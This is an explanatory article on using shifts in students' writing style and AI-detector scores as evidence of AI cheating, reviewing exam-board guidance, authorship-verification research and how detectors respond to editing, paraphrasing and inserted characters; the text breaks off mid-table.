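# Changes in writing style as evidence of AI cheating, and the burden on atypical writers

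## What does it mean to treat a change in writing style as evidence of cheating?

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely available in late 2022, almost any student has been able to produce a fluent essay in a few minutes, usually with no visible trace of where it came from. Many teachers therefore look for evidence in the writing itself. They suspect a text because it resembles a chatbot's prose, differs from the student's earlier work, or seems too good. Cheating here means breaking the AI rules set by a school, university or exam board. One course may forbid AI altogether, while another allows it for planning or correcting grammar.

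Bryan Drost, an education administrator in Ohio, describes one such accusation in ISTE+ASCD's *I Got Kicked Out of Class for Writing Too Well* (2026). About halfway through an online graduate course, Drost received a notice of disenrolment for using generative AI. The professor explained by email that the work was "too sophisticated" for an introductory course and the research too good and thorough. The paper was 15 pages long and covered the legal and ethical questions that AI raises in education. Drost had spent the previous five years as a state lead on student data privacy. At a hearing a week later, the professor cited the lengthy citations, impeccable grammar and level of the writing. Drost presented a CV, screenshots of the writing history, annotated articles and a video of a talk on the same material. The panel and the professor then withdrew the charge.

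This is Drost's own account, without the professor's side, but none of the reasons in it refers to Drost's earlier writing. The professor compared the paper with what a beginner should produce, and Drost was not a beginner.

### Three inferences

Someone who says "This reads like a machine" is comparing the text with machine prose in general, and doesn't need to know the writer to do so. A teacher can make the comparison from memory of chatbot answers. AI detection software estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, largely from how predictable the wording is. Both methods depend on machine prose having features that are rare in human writing.

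The University of Northampton's *Parting thoughts* describes people whose natural prose is impersonal, with unvaried syntax and repetitive paragraphs. Much chatbot output has the same traits. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* reports on a study in which superficial answers and answers that strayed from the question were "hallmarks" of AI scripts, but were also common in weaker students' work. A false positive occurs when a reader or a detector judges a person's own text to be AI-written.

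A teacher who says "This does not read like you" is comparing a text with earlier work by the same student, the baseline sample, which might be a classroom essay, an exam script or last term's coursework. A detector given only one text lacks this information, and the comparison protects students whose own prose has always looked a little mechanical. But the student must have written the baseline, the two texts must be similar enough in kind to compare, and the student's writing must not have changed much for ordinary reasons in between. A paragraph handwritten in a supervised half-hour and an essay typed after six weeks of drafting may not be similar enough. Even when all these conditions are met, a mismatch shows only that something changed, since a tutor, a parent, a proofreader or a paid ghostwriter can also make an essay sound unlike the student who submits it.

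An accuser who says "This is better than you can write" is comparing a text with an estimate of the writer's ability. This is easily confused with saying that the style doesn't match, but it is a stronger claim, because earlier work shows what someone did on a few occasions, not the most they could do. Often the accuser bases the estimate on the supposed limit of a group, such as beginners, sixteen-year-olds or people writing in their second language, rather than on anything about the individual. An unusually bad essay does not prompt this accusation, but a student who has worked hard and improved may well face it.

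In practice accusers conflate the three, which can make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose an investigator writes that an essay has AI-like vocabulary, is inconsistent with the student's previous work and exceeds the expected level. If all three claims rest on the same dozen unexpectedly formal words, the investigator has counted one observation three times. Each claim adds to the others only to the extent that it could have been false while they were true. For example, a text can be unlike its writer's earlier work without being good, and can resemble a chatbot's prose while matching everything the student has ever submitted.

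Each inference also goes wrong for different people. An atypical writer is someone whose honest writing differs from what a reader or detector expects, for example because of a second language, a disability or assistive technology such as dictation software. A person who learned English from model essays may write prose so regular that it looks machine-generated. A person who dictates some assignments and types others may produce work that seems to come from two writers. Teachers may underestimate a student because of their speech or spelling, and then accuse them of cheating when they write well. Drost was atypical only in comparison with the rest of the class.

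At best, all three inferences support the conclusion that AI produced some of the words, but they don't establish that the student broke a rule. The University of Northampton gives the example of a student who quotes or closely paraphrases a published source without knowing that AI wrote it. The accusation may then be wrong even if a detector correctly identifies the text as AI-generated.

### Why the evidence differs from plagiarism

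In an ordinary plagiarism case, the accuser can produce the copied source. Markus Goldbach, who built plagiarism-detection tools for a decade, writes in an opinion piece, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), that the source had a date and a matched sentence held up as evidence in a hearing. With generated text, he writes, "There is no source to match." Goldbach now sells software that documents the writing process, so he has a commercial reason to stress this difference. But the difference is real, because a chatbot composes a new answer to each request, and an investigator normally has no stored original to find.

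A student accused because their text matches another source can argue that the passage was in quotation marks, that the phrase is common, or that the other text came later. Both sides and the panel can examine the same two documents. A student told "this doesn't sound like you" has nothing comparable to examine. A detector's percentage helps less than it seems to, because it summarizes features of the suspected text and doesn't supply a second document. The student ends up trying to show that they didn't cheat, usually with drafts and notes that nobody had told them to keep. Such disputes can reach a court, as the Newby case in New York did.

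The contrast is not absolute. Examiners had the same problem with essays written to order by paid strangers long before language models existed. Some AI cases also contain facts that anyone can check, such as a citation to a book that does not exist. In one example in JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), an assessor thought that one part of a criminology candidate's work did not match the rest. Candidates were allowed to bring notes into that assessment, and the assessor found that this one had copied them word for word. The candidate then confirmed that an AI tool had written that section of the notes. The change in style prompted the assessor to investigate, but the case rested on the copied notes and the candidate's confirmation.

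### Comparing styles as official guidance

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which publishes common rules for the UK's main exam boards, first issued guidance on AI in April 2023. The version in force from 30 April 2025 advises teachers to compare a candidate's work with their earlier work. Under the heading "Comparison with previous work", it lists spelling and punctuation, grammar, style and tone, vocabulary, complexity and coherence, general understanding and "working level", and whether the work is handwritten or typed. It suggests using work from the classroom or from supervised conditions. This helps with one of the difficulties above, since a supervised baseline is more likely to be the student's own, but it doesn't address the difference in conditions.

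JCQ's full guidance calls comparison with a student's earlier work "useful" and says teachers "could consider" it, while its shorter *AI information sheet for teachers* gives the instruction "Compare with previous work". Teachers who doubt that work is authentic must investigate, and JCQ warns that accepting suspect work without further investigation is likely to count as staff malpractice. A teacher who notices a jump in quality and lets it pass therefore risks a malpractice finding.

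JCQ also lists sixteen possible indicators of misuse, which cover all three inferences. Several repeated conclusions in one essay, or a chatbot's disclaimer left in the text, would support "this reads like a machine". A difference from the language a student uses in class would support "this does not read like you", and vocabulary that does not fit the level of the qualification would support "this is better than you can write". JCQ attaches caveats to some of these, noting for instance that a user can instruct an AI tool to write at a different level. It does not group the indicators by what they compare, or say which are strong. A chatbot's disclaimer is close to conclusive, while American spelling is much weaker evidence, especially when the student learned English outside Britain.

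JCQ allows AI detectors as one part of "a holistic approach" and acknowledges that their accuracy varies with, among other things, a person's competence in English. It puts more trust in teachers. When it announced changes to the guidance, it reasoned that "Teachers know their students best" and that teachers and assessors are best placed to tell whether work is a student's own. This is plausible for a teacher who has read someone's essays for two years, but less so for an examiner who has never met the candidate. JCQ concedes that the check is harder for private candidates, who enter exams without a school that knows their usual standard.

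JCQ illustrates its advice with six cases, four of which began when someone noticed a mismatch of style or level. In A level history, a teacher found passages by two candidates that were inconsistent with the rest of their work and with their usual writing. Both admitted to using ChatGPT; one lost the whole qualification and the other lost all marks for the coursework. The criminology candidate also admitted to using AI. In art and design, a candidate had researched in their first language and translated the results into English with DeepL, an AI translation tool, without acknowledging it. The teacher spotted inconsistencies in the writing, and the candidate received zero for the component. The teacher was right that software had produced the English, but how far the ideas were the candidate's own was a separate question, which JCQ's account treats as having become impossible to answer.

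The remaining case, from GCSE religious studies, is the most troubling. An examiner reported a typed exam script for its frequent American spellings and for language and concepts too sophisticated for GCSE, the examination that most pupils in England take at sixteen. A detector gave a high probability of AI use. The candidate denied it, and the exam board removed all marks for the component. The school later said that the candidate's results were out of line with previous attainment. The board then put the candidate's other scripts through the detector and removed marks for every component it flagged. An investigation found that the school had set up the candidate's word processor incorrectly, leaving internet access available during the exam. The candidate may well have cheated, but JCQ's summary records only an opportunity, a detector score, and judgements of style and level, with no admission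 or log of a chatbot session.

These examples don't show how often teachers' suspicions are correct. JCQ chose them to illustrate proven malpractice, so they exclude students whom teachers suspected and then cleared.

Individual exam boards repeat the advice. Eduqas' *Guidance for teachers preventing AI misuse in assessments* lists "Sudden changes in quality or writing style" first among the signs to look for. Universities write their own rules, and some have moved away from judging the finished text. According to Goldbach, Indiana University's Kelley School of Business does not approve AI detectors, calling them "highly unreliable". That policy alone does not stop a lecturer from comparing styles by eye. The University of Bath goes further in how it designs assessments. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) explain in *Making AI work for students* that each assessment must either take place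 in a closed setting without AI or assume that students will use it.

### Why institutions rely on it

Institutions have serious reasons for acting on evidence of this kind. The most recent official account for England is the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the higher education regulator produced with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching. Between June and September 2026, they gathered the views of over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. They concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge being tested. In their view, this puts the credibility of degrees at risk and gives students less reason to learn.

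AI use is also close to universal among students. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who are officers of the two bodies, cite a finding by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, that 94% of students use generative AI in completing assessed work. The institute surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates. The figure includes uses that many courses permit, such as asking for an explanation of a difficult concept, so it doesn't measure cheating. But with use this common, it is reasonable for a teacher to wonder whether AI played some part in an essay.

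A university that ignores every suspicion of cheating in effect decides that honest students should be disadvantaged when classmates get better marks for generated essays. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that students were frustrated that their institutions did not seem able to tell human writing from AI writing. Some felt pressure to use AI themselves because it looked like the most reliable way to get a good grade. The OIA, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, says in its *Casework note* that universities are responsible for investigating concerns about academic standards, and for doing so fairly.

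The Office for Students' findings come from conversations, so they cannot show how many students cheat. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, counts 91 students or student representatives among the participants and calls the conclusions "fairly obvious". The Office for Students also found that detectors do not identify AI use consistently, that students are often unclear about what their institution allows, and that it is usually impossible to establish conclusively whether a student has kept to the policy. These findings make it difficult to rely on style as evidence, because when cheating is easy and hard to prove, a teacher has good reason to be suspicious but few chances to find out that a suspicion was wrong.

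So much depends on how an institution acts on a suspicion. The British government's *Senior leadership team briefing pack AI and coursework integrity* advises teachers who suspect AI use to first ask the student about the thinking and process behind the work, and to begin malpractice procedures only if concerns remain. Drost's professor began with the referral, and the information that settled the matter came out at the hearing a week later.

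## How much does one person's writing change without cheating?

JCQ tells teachers to compare a candidate's work with earlier work, which assumes that a person's style is steady enough for a change to mean something. Linguists relied on that assumption long before chatbots, mostly in work for courts and literary historians. They use authorship verification to decide whether the person who wrote a set of known texts also wrote a disputed one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) identifies two assumptions behind this method: that each person has a distinctive style, and that its features recur reliably enough across texts to allow a comparison. With students, the second assumption causes most of the trouble.

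### How authorship verification works

An investigator first collects a baseline sample. Software then counts features of style in that sample and in the disputed text. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are a common choice because they appear in every text, whatever its subject, and are hard to manipulate deliberately. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025), a study of student writing, counted 179 function words, along with sequences of three to six characters, word lengths, punctuation and patterns of parts of speech. Sentence length is another common choice.

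The analyst then combines the counts into a single distance. In Burrows's Delta, an influential method from 2002, the analyst takes each common word, finds the gap between its frequency in the two texts, and divides that gap by how much the word's frequency usually varies. The distance is the average of the results. Without the division, "the" would dominate the average because it is so common. The analyst then picks a threshold and treats any text beyond it as somebody else's work. With a lower threshold, the analyst catches more ghostwriters but also accuses more honest students.

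Here is a small example with invented numbers. A student has written several personal essays, and the threshold is 1.0.

| Feature | Baseline essays | Usual spread | Student's new personal essay | Classmate's personal essay | Student's lab report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" per 1,000 words | 50 | 12 | 53 | 65 | 74 |
| "I" per 1,000 words | 30 | 12 | 24 | 45 | 0 |
| "of" per 1,000 words | 24 | 6 | 27 | 33 | 36 |
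| Words per sentence | 16 | 4 | 19 | 12 | 22 |
| **Distance from baseline** | | | **0.5** | **1.25** | **2.0** |

In the lab report, "the" goes up by 24 per thousand words, which is twice its usual spread, so it contributes 2. The other rows contribute 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the average is 2.0. The student wrote every word of the report, yet it is further from the baseline than the classmate's essay, because lab reports avoid "I" and use many phrases like "the temperature of the solution". A threshold high enough to clear the report would also clear the classmate's essay if the student had handed that in.

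Real systems use many more features, and some also compare the text with other people's writing. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), for example, describes a method that first replaces most content words with grammatical labels to reduce the influence of topic. It then estimates how probable the remaining patterns are for the known author (similarity) and for a reference group (typicality). If the reference texts are personal essays too, a lab report should look improbable for both, and the result should be closer to "can't tell" than to an accusation. This protection disappears if the investigator chooses the wrong reference group.

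### Tests on students before ChatGPT

Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues (2019) ran a large test on school essays in Denmark, where pupils had begun buying assignments online. For *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools*, they obtained 131,095 essays by 10,095 pupils from the company behind a learning platform that most Danish high schools used. The average pupil had written 13 essays of about 5,900 characters each. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate whether two essays had the same author, then compared each disputed essay with all of the pupil's earlier ones. The system worked best when it gave a recent essay about 3.3 times as much weight as one from a year before, which suggests that pupils' styles changed over time.

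Stavngaard and colleagues had no confirmed ghostwritten essays, so they simulated them. For each of 3,688 pupils, they tested the system on the pupil's own latest essay and on an essay by another pupil picked at random. The system classified 87.5% of the essays correctly and detected 89.6% of those written by other pupils. A version of Burrows's Delta reached 67.7% accuracy on the same task.

The paper also gives a "false accusation rate" of 14.1%, which is the share of accusations that were wrong in a test where half the essays were swapped. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 15% of honest essays. A stricter setting reduced this to about 10%, but the share of swapped essays it caught fell to 82.5%. Stavngaard and colleagues point out that far fewer than half of real assignments are ghostwritten, so a school should expect a larger share of its accusations to be wrong.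 They thought the system good enough for practical use, but only as a warning to a teacher, who should have the final say.

*Investigating Writing Style Development in High School* (Lorenzen, Hjuler and Alstrup, 2019), the companion study, is more useful for judging honest change. It followed 3,688 pupils from the same collection for up to 30 months. The researchers scored how similar each later essay was to the pupil's first two, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sorted the pupils into five groups by how their scores changed over time. In one group of 512 pupils, similarity hardly changed and was still about 0.75 at the end. In another group of 884, it fell during the first year and then partly recovered, starting around the summer holiday.

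In one group of 603 pupils, about a sixth of the total, the last essays differed from the first as much as essays by two different pupils do. Essays in this group nearly doubled in length, and their level on a readability measure rose more than in any other group. The measure was designed for English, so it is only a rough guide to Danish. The pupils who looked most like cheats by the end therefore included those who seem to have improved most. A few may have used ghostwriters, since nobody had checked who wrote the essays, but Lorenzen and colleagues expected such cases to be rare. They also raised fairness as a concern, because a detector that relies on similarity would treat these groups very differently.

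At about the same time, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, released Authorship Investigate to help university administrators look into contract cheating, where a student gets somebody else to do an assignment. Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019) piloted an early version in *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* They gave 24 experienced markers bundles of 20 assignments, 14 legitimate and six from contract cheating sites. The markers judged each assignment unaided, then read the software's report and could change their minds. Detection of the bought work rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant difference in false positives.

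Even with the software's help, the markers missed about four in ten of the bought assignments. Turnitin funded the pilot and employed Ricksen, though the team had agreed in advance to publish whatever it found. An earlier experiment had produced a gain of 24 percentage points just by training markers better, according to Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software*. Some years after the pilot, and nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, Chapman University's *New Tool to Help Uncover Contract Cheating* (2024) was introducing the tool to staff.

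### AI text, and how much baseline it takes

A language model used as a ghostwriter can write in its own style or try to copy the student's. Oliveira and colleagues tested both situations using two collections of student writing from the University of Melbourne. In one, 46 students wrote short timed answers averaging 106 words. In the other, 20 master's students in software engineering wrote reports averaging about 1,000 words. The researchers trained their method only on human writing, then replaced some of the disputed texts with GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

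The method rejected 60.7% of the short AI answers and 78.9% of the long ones. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of a student's writing and told it to imitate the style, the rates rose to 73.8% and 80%, so imitation would not have helped a student cheat. But the method also put honest students at risk. It scored about 72% overall on the original human texts in both collections, and the published figures imply that it failed to recognise about a fifth of the students' own work.

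Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that specialist forensic methods also rejected most of GPT-4o's attempts to write like a particular person. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and in both studies the model produced the whole disputed text. AI use is harder to detect when a student writes a draft and lets a chatbot rework half the sentences.

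There is no agreed minimum for how much baseline text an investigator needs, but these studies used well more than most teachers have to hand. Zeng and Nini's social media test compared 2,000 words and punctuation marks of known writing with 500 of disputed writing. The Danish pupils' baselines contained about a dozen full essays. The quantity seems to matter a good deal, since a network of the same design in Lorenzen and colleagues' study was right only 72% of the time when it compared one essay with only one other.

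*Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most demanding estimate of how much writing an investigator needs. It modelled the writing of 40,000 people, using novels, emails, Reddit comments and Wikipedia contributions. It normally used 50 documents per person, each at least 100 words long, to learn the range of that person's styles. The number of styles found stopped growing at around 20 documents. With fewer than that, an investigator may not have seen some of the ways a student ordinarily writes.

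### Why honest writing shifts

Most people write in more than one style. Yadav and colleagues found that a single style best described only 21% of the writers they studied, while two to four styles best described 61%, and five or more the remaining 18%. These writers were not students, and some of the apparent styles may really be differences in topic, which the researchers concede they could not remove completely. Still, people who wrote in many different Reddit communities were much harder to recognise than people who kept to a few, and a student who takes chemistry, history and drama is more like the first group.

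Much of the variation in one person's writing comes from genre. For *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people from a German fan fiction site and built more than 150,000 pairs of texts. When they mapped the texts by measurable features of style, the texts grouped more by genre than by author. Still, across the three genres together, 80% of the features varied less within one author than between authors, though the figure was only 48% for reviews against stories. The best system also performed fairly well across some changes of genre after training on a mixture of genres. A change of genre therefore weakens a comparison without making it worthless, and how much it does so depends on the two genres.

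Time has a similar effect. In Kiefer and colleagues' reviews, the accuracy score for recognising a shared author (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.90 when two texts were less than a year apart and 0.69 when they were nine to ten years apart. Much of the fall came straight after the first year. Yadav and colleagues saw a sharp drop within 24 months, and the writers they studied had settled into a different style that was about as consistent as the old one. These people were all writing of their own accord, whereas schools and universities partly exist to change how students write, and the Danish pupils show how far that can go. A first-year essay is therefore a doubtful baseline for a third-year dissertation, even if the student wrote both honestly.

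Students writing in a second language have more to learn, and they rarely improve in everything at once. A learner may pick up academic phrases well before mastering articles and tenses, so fluent formulas can sit next to elementary mistakes. To a suspicious reader, that mix looks like pasted text. Authorship verification also seems to work less well on such writing. Oliveira and colleagues' method scored 63% on essays by Swedish university students of English, which averaged about 840 words. The best entry in a 2014 competition scored 71% on the same material. Uneven development is only one possible reason, because the essays also ranged over literature, argument and personal stories.

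Time pressure also changes how a person writes. The Swedish students had two or three weeks for an essay, while the Melbourne students had 20 minutes for their first four answers. A writer in a hurry uses the first word that comes to mind and leaves clumsy sentences unrevised. There is little evidence on how much this matters to verification. The software engineering collection combined a supervised classroom task with tasks that students did in their own time, so its errors include some effect of time pressure, but the results don't separate that effect from others.

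Help from other people also changes a student's writing. A tutor who spends a term on topic sentences will change how a student begins paragraphs. The Danish data recorded who submitted each essay and when, so a pupil with a good tutor would look the same as one who improved alone. A proofreader changes the writing more directly. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) observe in *Style as a Confound* that professional editing changes the language of a manuscript while leaving its author and content the same. Such editing also raises the scores of some AI detectors and lowers those of others.

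Assistive technology can change a student's writing suddenly. People tend to produce longer, looser sentences when they dictate than when they type, and the software handles the spelling. Word prediction suggests the next word, and a grammar checker removes errors. Oliveira and colleagues list typing and grammar mistakes among the features that help identify a writer, so a student with dyslexia who gets such software in January may lose some of the most recognisable features of their December work. This is an inference from what the methods count, and measuring the effect would require samples from the same students with and without the software.

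The newest cause is people picking up words from chatbots. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech to rule out copying and pasting. They analysed 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts and compared the frequency of words ChatGPT uses unusually often with their estimated frequency without ChatGPT. In unscripted science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below the estimate, around the time people began to recognise it as a sign of AI, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

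An experiment by the same team supports the idea that the chatbot was responsible. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment tested speech only minutes after the game, so it didn't measure how many such words end up in essays. But students also encounter chatbot vocabulary in their reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed by a language model.

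When "meticulous" first appears in a student's work, the student may have just learned the word. Research may already be picking up similar cases. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from students in the group without AI access. The paper suggests that some of these students used AI anyway, some naturally write like AI, and the detector made some mistakes.

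### Why a timed handwritten sample is a poor baseline

Teachers know who wrote the supervised classwork that JCQ suggests using as a baseline, but it differs from a coursework essay in almost every other way. The student writes the classwork by hand, so it is short and the spelling is the student's own. The student has no time to look up a better word, follow a source or move a paragraph. The essay has gone through several drafts on a computer that underlines mistakes, perhaps with comments from a teacher, and it is full of terms from the reading. Often the two are also in different genres and were written months apart.

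All of these differences will make the essay longer, more correct, more varied in vocabulary and more formal than the sample. A chatbot's essay would differ from the sample in the same ways, so comparing the two would flag a diligent student for having revised. The effect will be largest for students whose writing suffers most under exam conditions, such as slow writers, poor spellers and people working in a second language.

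Earlier coursework is a better match, but the teacher can't be sure who wrote it. As a compromise, the teacher could have students write a sample in class on computers, with the usual spelling tools, on a topic they have already read about, and let them revise it in a second session. This would remove several of the innocent explanations for a change in style, but it takes two lessons and produces only one text. Yadav and colleagues needed about 20 to see a writer's full range.

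### What a large, matched baseline can show

Suppose a university holds fifteen essays by a student from the past year, all typed at home for similar courses, and has good reason to think that the student wrote them. The style of the sixteenth is far outside their range, and other students' work shows that such jumps are rare. This is the best case for authorship verification, and the evidence deserves to be taken seriously. With baselines of roughly this size, the Danish system correctly distinguished a pupil's own work from someone else's seven times out of eight, and its results were not biased by familiarity with the pupil or by long words. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, people's writing differs because each of us stores a slightly different stock of ready-made phrases through years of use. For example, one academic habitually writes "it is known that" and another "it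 is well established that".

A good method can also point to the sentences that produced the result, so the student and a panel can discuss the same passages. The result can help the student, too. If an essay that seemed too good fits comfortably among the fifteen earlier ones, the teacher's impression was probably wrong.

The score still needs adjusting before anyone relies on it. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) show in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that raw scores can greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence, especially in long or repetitive texts, where the same habit is counted many times. The usual remedy is to run the method on many pairs of texts whose authors are known and see how often each score is right. Those texts should resemble the case, so a method tuned on newspaper articles must be checked again before anyone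 uses it on nursing students' reflective journals. Barlow and colleagues propose simpler corrections that avoid this step and do about as well, but their method still requires a suitable set of other people's writing for comparison. Even a properly adjusted score doesn't give the chance that a particular student cheated, because that also depends on how common cheating is.

Even a perfect result would not show what caused the change or whether it broke a rule. The method can't assess a first assignment, or a student's first lab report, because there is no earlier work of the same kind to compare it with. It can also miss students who use chatbots throughout their degree, a problem that seldom arose with ghostwriting. Someone who has generated every essay since the first week has a large, consistent baseline, and the next generated essay may well match it.

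## What do AI detectors measure, and how does improving a text alter the score?

An AI detector doesn't need a sample of the student's earlier writing, so a teacher can use one on a first assignment or with students they don't know. But it has to tell machine prose from human prose in general. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, some compare the text with what a language model would have written, and some are trained on examples labelled as human or machine writing.

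### Predictable words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A detector can run a finished text through such a model and record the probability of each token. Chatbots tend to produce tokens with high probabilities, so a text made almost entirely of such tokens looks machine-written.

Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number. For a text of N words, the formula is:

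perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is therefore roughly the number of equally likely options the model had for each word.

Suppose an email begins "Please reply" and a model gives these invented probabilities to two ways of finishing it:

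| Ending | Probability of each word | Average logarithm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as soon as possible" | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | −0.48 | 1.6 |
| "before the toast burns" | 0.05, 0.2, 0.0005, 0.1 | −3.63 | 37.6 |

More than half of the second ending's total comes from the word "toast". In a long essay, one odd word matters much less, and the number mostly reflects the writer's habits.

The simplest detector, log-likelihood, uses the average logarithm in the third column. Log-rank uses each word's position in the model's ranked list of predictions, and GLTR looks at how those positions are spread across the text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of each word was. All four depend on which model does the scoring, so no level of perplexity indicates AI in every system. They also can't show why a text is predictable, since a phrase like "as soon as possible" gets the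 same score whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Popular explanations of detectors often also mention "burstiness", usually meaning variation in sentence length. A paragraph with sentences of 15, 16, 14 and 15 words has the same average sentence length as one with sentences of 4, 31, 9 and 16 words, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.7 words for the first and 10.2 for the second. The theory is that people write more like the second paragraph, but plenty of people don't, especially in lab reports or after a teacher has told them to keep their sentences short.

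Researchers also use "burstiness" for other kinds of unevenness. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used it for how widely word frequencies vary. They compared about 45,000 human and AI texts, using eight language models and five genres. Burstiness in this sense was a strong clue when they pooled all the texts, but it wasn't consistently important across genres and models. Average sentence length was of little use, and they did not test variation in sentence length. The most dependable clues were how varied the vocabulary was and how evenly word frequencies were spread, and the AI texts scored higher on both.

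### Comparing a text with a model's own choices

Raw perplexity is a weak test for AI writing because text on some subjects is harder to predict than text on others. A chatbot's essay on an obscure beetle may have a higher perplexity than a student's essay on recycling. Zero-shot detectors, which are not trained on labelled examples of human and AI text, try to correct for this by estimating what a language model would have written at each point in the text.

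Fast-DetectGPT compares the log-probability of the writer's words with that of alternatives a model could have generated. It subtracts the average for the alternatives and divides the result by their standard deviation. A high score means the writer kept choosing words at least as likely as the alternatives. Binoculars uses two related models. It measures how poorly one model predicts the text, then divides that by how poorly the same model predicts the other model's word choices. If an unusual topic such as beetles makes everything harder to predict, both numbers rise, so the ratio should change less than either number alone.

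*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on reviews of scientific papers. The researchers set the thresholds so strictly that neither tool flagged any human review in a calibration set. At those thresholds, Binoculars caught only about 22% of the reviews that newer models had written from varied prompts, and Fast-DetectGPT caught about 70%. A detector can have a very low false positive rate partly because it flags very few texts.

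### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" to tell the two apart. Its developers don't have to specify which features to look for. Open examples include MAGE, trained on the output of many language models, and RADAR, trained to withstand paraphrasing. Two of the best-known commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, also rely on trained networks. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI ones so that the network can't tell them apart by subject.

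The common claim that detectors "just measure perplexity" therefore describes Pangram poorly. Pangram also wrongly flags untouched human writing much less often than the reputation of detectors suggests. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In the abstracts test, however, the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed varied greatly with the version of the language model that rewrote them.

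Application essays are closer to coursework than scientific abstracts and web pages are. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers broadened the definition of a flag to include "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate on the same essays rose about tenfold.

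### Thresholds, and what a score of 90% means

Like authorship verification, AI detection needs a threshold, with the same trade-off between missed cheats and false accusations. The sensible way to calibrate it is to run the detector on texts known to be human-written and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them.

That 1% holds only for texts like those used for calibration. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) calibrated nine detectors in this way and then altered the human texts. After paraphrasing, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT between 7% and 20%, depending on which model did the scoring, while log-likelihood flagged none. Inserting invisible "zero-width" characters raised the share flagged to 62% for Binoculars and 98% for log-likelihood. Students can introduce these characters by accident when they copy text from one program to another. Misspellings and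 alternative spellings made almost no difference.

A result of "90% AI" can be a detector's judgement of how much AI contributed to a text, or the share of the text's passages that it flagged. Pangram Labs (2026) describes a score of the first kind in the model card for version 3.3. The score runs from 0 to 1, where up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 or more means AI, and the bands between mean light or moderate AI assistance. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used a figure of the second kind in 2026 when they rejected 178 position papers for substantial AI use.

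Some detectors do offer a probability. GPTZero describes part of its system as determining "the probability and confidence that a text was created by AI", and an open detector called *Vanguard* gives a single probability and by default treats anything above 0.5 as AI. But as with authorship scores, a score of 90% doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that a particular student cheated. A classifier's probabilities depend on the mix of human and AI texts it was trained on, which may be very different from the mix in a seminar of twenty. The seminar's rules may also have allowed the help the student used.

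### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of how a detector's score changes when a person improves the text. They used 135,389 documents from 2018 to 2025 from Wordvice, a company that edits English for non-native writers. Each document came in two versions, the customer's original and a native-speaking editor's revision. Just over half of the orders were for academic editing, and more than a third were for admissions documents. The median document was 950 words long and had 196 edits. Company rules let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation, but not to rewrite anything.

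Earlier research, including Liang and colleagues' test on essays by learners of English, compared different groups of writers, which may also differ in topic, purpose and education. Comparing each document with an edited version of itself removes those differences. A detector that responded only to whether a person or a machine had written the text should give both versions nearly the same score.

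The team ran 13 openly available detectors on the pairs. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced more than a few, they treated every flag as a false positive:

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
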